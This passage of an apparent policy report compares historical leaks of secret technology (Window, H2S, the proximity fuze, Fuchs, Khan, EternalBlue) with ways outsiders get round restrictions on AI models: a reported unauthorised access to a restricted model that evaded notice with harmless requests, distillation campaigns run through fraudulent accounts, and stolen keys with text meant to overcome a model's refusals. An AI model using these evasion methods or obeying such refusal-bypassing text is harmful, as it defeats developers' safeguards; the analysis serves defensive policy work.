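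Even if both companies complied with the NSA's reported request, it would reduce the number of searchers by at most two. It would not stop a foreign laboratory, or anyone using a capable open-weight model. In hacking, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4 to 7 months. The lag could be longer for advanced mathematics, but it would have to be many times longer to last until the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031.

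A pause also has a drawback for defenders. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that people with the best AI models should try to break encryption, because cryptographers trust a system only after strong attacks have failed. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop looking, a flaw in the new standards may stay hidden until millions of devices depend on them. The small team that The New York Times described could avoid part of this problem if it kept testing the standards and told their designers what it found, but fewer people would check its work.

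Cloudflare has brought its target for post-quantum encryption forward to 2027, and Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, has already begun switching to it. Companies like these can protect many customers at once, so even a few months of secrecy could help if they were given enough detail to fix the most exposed systems first. Hospitals and factories with old equipment will need much longer.

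Until they finish, the developers and the NSA must also protect the unpublished findings from intruders. Limits on outgoing data might slow a thief copying terabytes of model weights, but a description of an attack could be smaller than an ordinary email attachment.

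## What happened when earlier secret technologies were captured, stolen or leaked?

GCHQ and IBM lost their cryptographic secrets because outsiders made the same discoveries. A rival can also get a secret directly, by capturing equipment in use, using an insider, or picking up a leaked tool. Six cases from the Second World War to 2017 differ widely in how soon the rival benefited and how much the owner gained from the secret before losing it.

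### Window: a secret both sides already knew

Window, a British device for confusing German radar, consisted of strips of metallised paper that bombers dropped in bundles. If the strips were the right length for the radar's wavelength, a bundle weighing a few pounds gave an echo much like a bomber's. A radar operator could in principle pick out the real aircraft because it moved much faster than the drifting paper, but had only a few minutes to do so. In *The Hinge of Fate*, Churchill credits the idea to his scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, who suggested it in 1937.

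Britain's Chiefs of Staff approved the use of Window, paper strips dropped from aircraft to blind radar, in April 1942. They withdrew permission after Cherwell pointed out that the strips would blind the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns. Anyone who found the strips on the ground could copy them, so German bombers might soon use them over England. This account comes from the official British history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), which was written with full access to government documents.

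Sir Sholto Douglas, the head of Fighter Command, wanted to keep Window secret because his pilots would have to find the German bombers if Germany used it too. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, wanted to use it at once. For him, the decisive evidence was an October 1942 intelligence report that called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. Gossip about Window had also spread through the Royal Air Force (RAF), and the Daily Mirror had printed a cartoon inspired by it.

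Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, had the most to gain from Window but did not press for it that autumn. In his memoirs he claimed he had been certain in 1942 that the time had come to use it. The official historians found his apparent indifference at the time hard to explain.

By spring 1943 the Air Staff thought Window might save 35 percent of the bombers that Germany was shooting down. In June the Air Ministry halved its estimate of the largest raid that German long-range bombers could mount, from 150–200 aircraft to 75–100. But a conference in April had learned that factories were making too little Window and cutting it to the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use until after the invasion of Sicily. Churchill finally accepted responsibility for the decision to use Window at a meeting on 15 July. His memoir describes a conference on 22 June, but the official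 history cites the record of the July meeting.

On the night of 24 July, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg and lost 12, or 1.5 percent. In the preceding campaign against the Ruhr, it had lost 4.7 percent on its major raids.

The advantage soon shrank. German day fighters began attacking bombers at night by the light of searchlights, without help from radar. According to a glossary in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), engineers modified the Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns, to reduce the effect of the strips. In three raids on Berlin between 23 August and 4 September, Bomber Command lost 125 aircraft in 1,669 sorties, or 7.5 percent. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than Hamburg, so Window's reduced effect explains only part of the difference. From late July to mid-November, the average loss on major raids against Germany was 4.1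 percent. Webster and Frankland believe that without Window, it would have been higher than in the Ruhr.

Germany had its own version, and Hermann Göring, the head of its air force, had ordered all papers about it impounded. According to Churchill, the Germans held it back for the same reason as the British. They used it in the winter and spring of 1943–44, when they had too few bombers left to benefit much.

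Britain had therefore spent about 16 months hiding Window from Germany, which already understood it. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, calculated that Window could have saved 230 British bombers between 1 April and 14 July 1943, most of them with crews of seven. A German version would have saved 16 German bombers. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength.

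Churchill argued that Britain had released Window "at about the right time", because nobody could be sure how strong the German bomber force was, and new raids on a poorly defended country would have damaged morale. That is a reasonable defence of withholding it in 1942, but a much less convincing one for 1943, when the government's own figures showed that Britain was losing about 30 bombers for every one Germany lost.

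### H2S: a radar captured within days

H2S was a British radar that showed bomber crews a rough map of the ground through cloud and darkness. It depended on the cavity magnetron, a device built in a block of copper that produced powerful radio waves about nine centimetres long. Older airborne sets used waves of about 1.5 metres. The shorter waves gave a sharper picture and needed a much smaller antenna.

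Germany was bound to shoot down some of the bombers that carried H2S radar, and no explosive charge of a reasonable size would reliably destroy the magnetron's copper block. Cherwell therefore wanted the designers to use the klystron, which was more fragile and made mostly of glass. In tests, a klystron set could detect a town from 10 miles away and a magnetron set from 35 miles. The designers also argued that Germany would need two years to turn a captured magnetron into a working radar.

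Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines, had a different objection. The U-boats carried receivers that warned them of the older radar, and Coastal Command was about to change to the new wavelength. If Germany captured an H2S set, it could build a receiver for that wavelength too. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, says Coastal Command strongly opposed using H2S over land for this reason. The two commands also competed for equipment. In an interview for Web of Stories, Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S team, recalled hearing that Harris had once telephoned Churchill to overturn a decision that favoured Coastal Command.

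Churchill released the magnetron to Bomber Command in September 1942. Crews first used H2S, the radar built around it, in an attack on 30 January 1943. Three nights later a German night fighter shot down a bomber carrying H2S near Rotterdam, and technicians salvaged all of the radar set except the display. By 23 February a group of German specialists was meeting to study the "Rotterdam apparatus".

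Germany produced a countermeasure long before it produced a copy. In September 1943, seven months after the crash, it introduced Naxos, a receiver that detected the new wavelength. One version guided night fighters towards bombers using H2S, and another warned U-boats of approaching aircraft. The first German night-fighter radar with a magnetron did not enter service until April 1945, which was slightly longer than the two years the designers had estimated. Only about 25 sets were used.

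Germany was similarly slow to exploit Monica, a British radar that warned bombers of fighters behind them. The Germans captured a set in February 1943, a week after Monica entered service, but did not introduce a receiver that homed on its signals until early 1944. That July a German pilot landed at an English airfield by mistake, and the British captured the receiver in his aircraft.

The magnetron was less of a secret than the British had believed. Lovell later met Otto Hachenberg, who had examined the wreckage as a young engineer at Telefunken. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell recalled reading Hachenberg's February 1943 report, which described the device as a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell then obtained the Russian papers and found that scientists in Leningrad had built a similar magnetron in the 1930s. Germany had not used the idea because a device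 that worked on a laboratory bench needed much more engineering before it could fly in an aircraft, and because, according to Hachenberg, Hitler had ordered engineers to concentrate on equipment they already had.

The capture did less harm than Coastal Command had feared. Germany withdrew most of its U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes in May 1943, four months before Naxos appeared. British bomber losses were lower after Germany introduced Naxos than before, but so much else had changed that the comparison is weak evidence of Naxos's effect.

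Secrecy may also have harmed the British war effort. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Lovell estimated that it had delayed the equipment by six months. He thought the delay made little difference to Bomber Command, which had other navigation aids by then, but that Coastal Command could have saved nearly a million tons of merchant shipping in that time. Lovell had built the equipment, so he had an interest in the answer, and he admitted that the figure was "just calculation". If he was even roughly right, Britain lost many ships by keeping the magnetron secret, even though the enemy could already have read about it in Russian.

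### The proximity fuze: safe at sea, forbidden on land

The Allies found a better compromise for the proximity fuze, a small radio set in the nose of a shell. It transmitted a signal and detonated the shell when the reflection showed that a target was close. Gunners no longer had to score a direct hit or set a timer precisely. By the end of the war, 112 companies had helped produce 22 million of these fuzes, according to Carnegie Science's *Developing proximity fuze*.

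A shell that failed to explode on land could give the enemy an intact fuze. General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, feared that German gunners would use copies against his bombers. Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British forces, banned the fuze's use wherever the enemy might recover one.

The Allies in effect staged the proximity fuze's release by place, using it first where the enemy could not recover unexploded shells. Shells fired at sea sank, so the US Navy could use the fuze against aircraft. The cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese dive bomber with it on 5 January 1943, the fuze's first success in combat according to NavWeaps, a naval reference site. In the summer of 1944, gunners in England used it against V-1 flying bombs, where Germany could not recover the shells either.

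General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in western Europe, also wanted the proximity fuze for his artillery, because a shell that burst just above the ground was far deadlier to troops than one that buried itself before exploding. *Proximity fuze*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, says that he protested vehemently against the ban and that his artillery first used the fuze in the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944. General George Patton wrote that his army killed about 700 Germans with it near Echternach on the night of 25 December. *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge* (Ross, 2013), a veteran's account, dates the first use on land several weeks earlier, but this is based on the veteran's belief about what he saw.

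Germany may have captured some of the fuzes during the battle. According to Flight Journal, American intelligence estimated in February 1945 that Germany would need at least six months to start producing its own. If German troops captured the first examples in mid-December, production could have started in mid-June at the earliest, after Germany's surrender in May.

German engineers had started work on proximity fuzes in the 1930s, so they already had the idea. The hard part was mass-producing radio parts that could survive being fired from a gun. An intact fuze would have given them a working design, but they would still have needed factories that could make the parts.

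The ban thus kept the fuze out of enemy hands until it was almost too late for its capture to matter. Nobody can say how many Allied soldiers the fuze would have saved in Normandy had it been allowed there. The secrecy also lasted longer than it was needed, since a technical history of the American work on fuzes for bombs and rockets stayed secret until 1960, according to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*.

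### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The United States and Britain kept the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union, although it was their ally against Germany. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, hoping to prevent an arms race, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb. They refused. By then Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, had been spying for the Soviet Union for about three years.

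An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts that Klaus Fuchs came to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. The Americans had relied on British assurances about his loyalty. In June 1945, more than a month before the first atomic test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Limiting entry to people who worked on the weapon would not have stopped him, because he was one of them.

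The Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb on 29 August 1949. It had held the design for about four years, but it first had to find uranium, build reactors, extract plutonium from the used fuel and make the explosives. Its first plutonium-production reactor started only in June 1948.

Estimates of the time Fuchs saved are fairly consistent, even though they come from people with different interests.

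| Source | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | One to two years |
| Georgy Flerov, Soviet physicist | One or two years at most, for spies such as Fuchs |
| A recent estimate cited by History Today | Six months to two years |
| Estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists | About two years, for all the atomic spies together |

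Dean's figure appeared in a news report of November 1950, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Flerov, who had warned Stalin about the silence in the physics journals, gave his figure in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). As a veteran of the Soviet project, he had a reason to play down the spies' contribution. Former Soviet intelligence officers had a reason to play it up, and in the 1990s some claimed that their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists responded by publishing the secret record, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but showed that it had left them many problems to solve. The Federation of American Scientists does not separate Fuchs's contribution from that of other spies.

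The historian David Holloway, who studied the Soviet programme in *Stalin and the Bomb*, concluded that it could have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. Frank Close, a physicist and biographer of Fuchs, judged that the stolen information formed the basis of the Soviet project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. These judgements are compatible, because the Soviet scientists could use Fuchs's design as their starting point and still have to wait for the plutonium.

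The theft probably shortened the United States' four-year monopoly by a year or so. American officials took years to learn that they had lost the secret. In 1949 American codebreakers deciphered a wartime message that exposed Fuchs, and he confessed in January 1950. British police arrested him that February, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. Four days after Fuchs's written confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to the Bulletin's article, it is unclear whether Fuchs affected that decision, but the case definitely influenced a second order from Truman.

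### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Klaus Fuchs gave information about the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, which had many excellent physicists. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which had much less nuclear industry, and later helped sell the technology to other countries.

The designs were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together, and their joint company, URENCO, planned to sell reactor fuel. The three governments classified the designs but relied on outside firms for some of the engineering. One of these firms, FDO in Amsterdam, hired Khan in 1972.

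A Dutch government inquiry later established that in autumn 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious of Khan and told his superiors. In October 1975 Khan's employer, FDO, moved him to less sensitive work, and in December he left for Pakistan and did not return to his job. He took knowledge of two centrifuge designs and of the companies that supplied the parts, and knowing the suppliers may have been just as useful as knowing the designs.

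The authorities could have stopped Khan but chose to watch him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could learn more about his contacts. If Lubbers was right, the CIA gained intelligence about Khan's network by letting the designs escape.

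Pakistan still needed special metals, precision machine tools and equipment to control motor speeds, and it bought many of these from European firms. It could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after Khan's return, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

By then Khan and his associates had been selling centrifuge technology for years. The customers had very different results.

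- **Iran** obtained centrifuge drawings and some parts in 1987. It announced in April 2006 that a set of 164 machines had produced uranium suitable for reactor fuel. Diplomatic pressure, which led it to suspend enrichment for part of 2003 to 2006, accounts for some of the 19 years.
- **Libya** began receiving centrifuges in 1997 and later received drawings for a nuclear weapon. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. It had produced no enriched uranium.
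- **North Korea** received about two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that it said held 2,000 machines.

Libya had money, plans and a supplier willing to sell it almost everything, but too few skilled engineers to make the parts work together. North Korea already had an experienced nuclear industry, although outsiders cannot tell how much Khan contributed to its success.

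Secrecy and export controls had slowed the spread of centrifuges, but neither could undo the original theft. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, later found that the network had stored sensitive designs electronically, so investigators could not be sure they had recovered every copy.

### EternalBlue: a weapon ready to use

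EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. An intruder could use it to take control of a vulnerable computer over a network, without a password or a mistake by its owner. The Washington Post, citing former officials, reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Some people in the agency thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret because the exploit produced a great deal of intelligence.

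In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the NSA's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. According to The Washington Post, once the agency learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft about a flaw in the company's software that one of the tools exploited.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
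| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry was a program that encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment and copied itself to other vulnerable machines. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. The health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the real total at more than 19,000. The affected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures, such as installing the patch or managing their firewalls better.

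NotPetya started with a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed data on computers around the world. Inside a company's network, it spread through EternalBlue and another leaked NSA exploit. It also stole passwords, which let it infect computers that already had the patch. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. It is unclear how much of this damage EternalBlue caused, because NotPetya had other ways to spread. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

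Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued after WannaCry that governments should report flaws to software makers instead of storing them. If the NSA had reported the flaw WannaCry used in 2012, users would have had years to install the patch. The patch would also have helped attackers find the flaw, and some computers would still have been unpatched in 2017, but probably far fewer. Keeping the flaw secret gave the NSA five years of intelligence, whose value the public cannot judge. The NSA did eventually warn Microsoft, which let careful users install the patch a month before the flaw was made public.

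### Did another group copy the tools first?

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to get hold of the NSA's methods. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group called Buckeye had used a related tool since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Other researchers and American prosecutors have linked Buckeye to China.

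Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, a hidden program that the NSA's exploits installed on a victim's computer. It delivered the program with an attack it had built itself, not with EternalBlue. That attack relied on two Windows flaws, one of which other exploits in the leak also used. Symantec found no sign that the group had the rest of the NSA's collection, and Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that later leaked.

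Symantec favored the explanation that Buckeye had observed an NSA attack, perhaps by recording network traffic, and built its tool from what it saw. This would be like recovering a radar from a crashed bomber. Symantec saw less evidence that the group had broken into a poorly protected NSA server or obtained the tool from an insider, but could not rule out either.

A later discovery makes the first explanation more plausible. In 2021 the security company Check Point reported that another group linked to China had copied a different American exploit by 2014, about three years before the public leak. Check Point also thought the group had probably captured the exploit during an attack. Neither company could prove how the tools had changed hands.

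### What the cases have in common

The table compares what each owner lost and how soon the other side benefited.

| Technology | How control failed | When the other side gained | What the delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | Germany already understood it, and its use over Hamburg showed it in action | Partial countermeasures within weeks | Protection against German bombers that were too few to exploit it |
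| H2S | Germany shot down a bomber three nights after first use | A detector in seven months, a radar in 26 | Little, apart from postponing the capture |
| Proximity fuze | Germany may have captured examples in December 1944 | Not before the war ended | Nearly two years of use at sea without a German copy |
| Atomic bomb | Fuchs passed on the design | A test after four years, probably a year or so early | A four-year American monopoly |
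| Centrifuges | Khan took the designs to Pakistan | About a decade for Pakistan, longer for Iran | Time for export controls, which slowed the buyers |
| EternalBlue | The Shadow Brokers published it | WannaCry in 28 days | Over five years of intelligence, then a month to install the patch |

One lesson is that using a secret technology exposes it. H2S and Monica are the clearest examples, because Germany captured both within days of their first use. Buckeye's tool is probably another. The owner can reduce the risk by choosing where to use the technology, as with the proximity fuze, and EternalBlue stayed out of public view through years of careful use. Leaving a technology unused doesn't reliably protect it either. Fuchs gave away secrets of the bomb before anyone had tested it, and Britain held back Window even though Germany had thought of it independently.

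A stolen design is still partly protected if the copier needs skill, materials and time to use it. This was true of the magnetron and the bomb, and most clearly of Libya, which bought a nuclear programme it could not make work. EternalBlue lacked this protection because the Shadow Brokers published a finished tool that anyone with moderate skill and an ordinary computer could run. Window was easy to make, although Germany still needed bombers to benefit from it.

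Rivals can also develop a countermeasure much sooner than a copy. German engineers could build a detector for H2S radar once they knew its wavelength, but copying the radar required a new manufacturing process. An owner who considers only how long copying would take will therefore overestimate how long the technology's advantage will last.

Selection bias limits both lessons, because people write about these technologies when control failed or nearly failed, and a secret that held may never appear in an archive. The public knows about GCHQ's early work on encryption only because the agency chose to reveal it. The cases therefore cannot show how often secrecy fails, and they probably make it look weaker than it is. But some thefts also stay hidden. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that perhaps ten Western scientists who passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union are still unknown,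 and Fuchs might have stayed unknown too if one message had not been deciphered.

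## How do people get round access restrictions?

People can get round access restrictions without obtaining a model's weights. Outsiders have used a restricted model through a supplier's access, trained rival models on the answers of public ones, and run attacks on other people's AI accounts and servers. Hosted models are exposed to capture because their answers leave the developer's computers every time someone uses them.

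### The Mythos breach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected defenders. A small group of outsiders reportedly began using it the same day. They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg first reported the story on 21 April, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

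Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and on screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. By its account, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's services. The group then guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group learned of these naming habits from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The hackers had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Weaknesses at the contractor, Mercor and LiteLLM thus helped the group reach Anthropic's model.

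Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. In these statements, it did not confirm the contractor's role, the guessed location or the date of first access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the investigation's conclusions, so those details still rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

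Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights. It could only send requests to a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut off its access. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Tom's Hardware reports that members had asked the model only for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. A filter for exploits will not flag a request for a website. Someone who used the model for hacking would have run a greater risk of detection.

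David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, but the lack of other reports is only weak evidence that nobody else got in, because a more disciplined group would have had no reason to show a journalist its screenshots.

### Why every partner adds a way in

Lindner also considered a leak nearly inevitable, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If n organisations have access and each has a probability p of letting an outsider in during a year, then:

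chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 partners has a 1 percent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent. The table repeats the calculation for three approximate sizes of Project Glasswing: the eleven outside launch partners, those partners plus the first group of additional organisations, and the total after Anthropic added about 150 more.

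| Organisations with access | Chance of a breach if each has a 1% risk | Chance if each has a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The risk figures are invented, but they show that making each organisation ten times safer can reduce risk more than cutting the programme from 200 members to 50, while keeping the other 150 defenders in it. This is the best argument for the rules on logins, keys and devices that Anthropic and OpenAI later added to their programmes.

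Partners' contractors add to the risk. If each of the 50 partners gives access to two contractors, 150 organisations have access, and at a 1 percent risk each, the chance of at least one breach rises to 78 percent. The developer may never have checked some of these organisations.

The formula assumes that the organisations fail independently, but many use the same software, so one flaw could expose several at once. If each organisation's risk stays the same, this overlap makes a year without any breach more likely. It would also make a bad year worse, because the developer would have to close many openings at the same time.

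### What distillation copies

Anyone with an account can attempt distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work or set exercises for it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Through distillation, a weaker model can learn how a stronger one divides a problem into steps, uses tools and checks its work. It does not receive the stronger model's weights, architecture or original training data, and whoever copies it still needs a capable model of their own and the chips to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that refusals are unlikely to carry over, so a distilled model may have the skill without the safeguards.

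Staged release gives some protection against distillation, because a skill that never appears in a model's answers is hard to copy. A company that distils Claude Fable 5 mostly gets answers that passed Fable's safeguards, which block much of the dangerous work that Mythos 5 would do for a vetted user. The protection is partial because a model that gets better at programming and reasoning usually also gets better at finding software flaws.

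A single request rarely reveals that a user is distilling a model. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest customer could easily send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### Anthropic's accusations

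On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, coding, using computers, interpreting images |
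| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from network addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published these findings without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

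In June Anthropic told American lawmakers about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 per account per day. A programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send more, so a limit low enough to stop the average account would also have stopped honest customers.

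Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but people there can buy it on a grey market. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes resellers known as transfer stations, which pass customers' requests to American models and hide where the requests came from. Students, professors and programmers use them, sometimes paying 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk, share one subscription among several customers and sell records of the conversations to model developers.

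This last practice is especially hard to detect because the requests are ordinary. A student who asks Claude to correct a program wants the program to work, and her request becomes material for distillation only when the reseller sells the record.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) formally made the accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

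The advisory alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). If this is right, distillation may have shortened the head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

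The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this and presented no direct evidence that the state had directed the companies.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, according to Shepard (2026) in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry attributed that progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

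### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work and say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim in February, that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes only that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

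The public evidence fits the weaker claims better. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, although it may have obtained more from other American developers. Fable 5 had been available to the public for about three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, so Fable 5's answers probably influenced only the last stages of K3's training. The advisory's list for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first version of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, but they do not make this clear.

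We can't settle the question by volume either. A few billion distilled tokens are a small share of the trillions used to train a large model, but a small set of very good examples, used late in training, can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers, but only the accused companies have the material to do that.

Both sides have a reason to exaggerate. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, while Chinese developers want credit for their engineering. Distillation probably saved those developers time and money, but the agencies have not publicly shown that it mattered more than the companies' own research.

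Some American developers have also copied from others or been accused of it. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for training on their work without permission. These disputes may weaken the developers' moral complaint about copying, but they do not make the copied skills less dangerous.

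### Stolen keys and exposed servers

A criminal who only wants to use a model can take over someone else's access, for example by stealing the API key for a paid account or by using a company's own AI server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported on a decoy it had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most were checks on which models were available, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files, so the total measures how often people look for such servers, not how many attacks succeed.

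One group sent the decoy full instructions for an automated attacker that would find vulnerable computers, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that generate cryptocurrency, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The group also included text designed to overcome a commercial model's refusals. Symantec did not carry out the instructions, so it learned what the group intended but not whether the attacks would have worked.

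When an attacker uses a stolen key or a company's own server, the victim pays for the computing and the attacker stays anonymous. The developer sees the victim's account if the key is stolen, and may ban the victim. If the attacker uses a company's server, there may be no developer watching. Sysdig, a security company, cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

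Most of those servers probably run open-weight models, so a hijacker gains free computing and a place to hide, but no access to restricted capabilities. A key stolen from an approved security team would be much more valuable. Anthropic limits such keys to seven days, so one stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. That limits the damage, but OpenAI's Astra took less than 12 hours to take control of a hardened operating system in a test.

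### What the countermeasures catch and cost

Developers have four main defences against these methods.

| Defence | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | People who open many accounts under invented names | Forged papers, real people paid to pass the check, insiders | Delay, lost privacy, exclusion of people without suitable documents |
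| Network limits | Connections from blocked countries or unapproved computers | Requests relayed through permitted places | Blocked travellers, remote workers and residents of excluded countries |
| Monitoring across accounts | Groups with the same timing, payment details or prompts | Small campaigns and records bought from ordinary users | Stored data, false alarms for heavy users |
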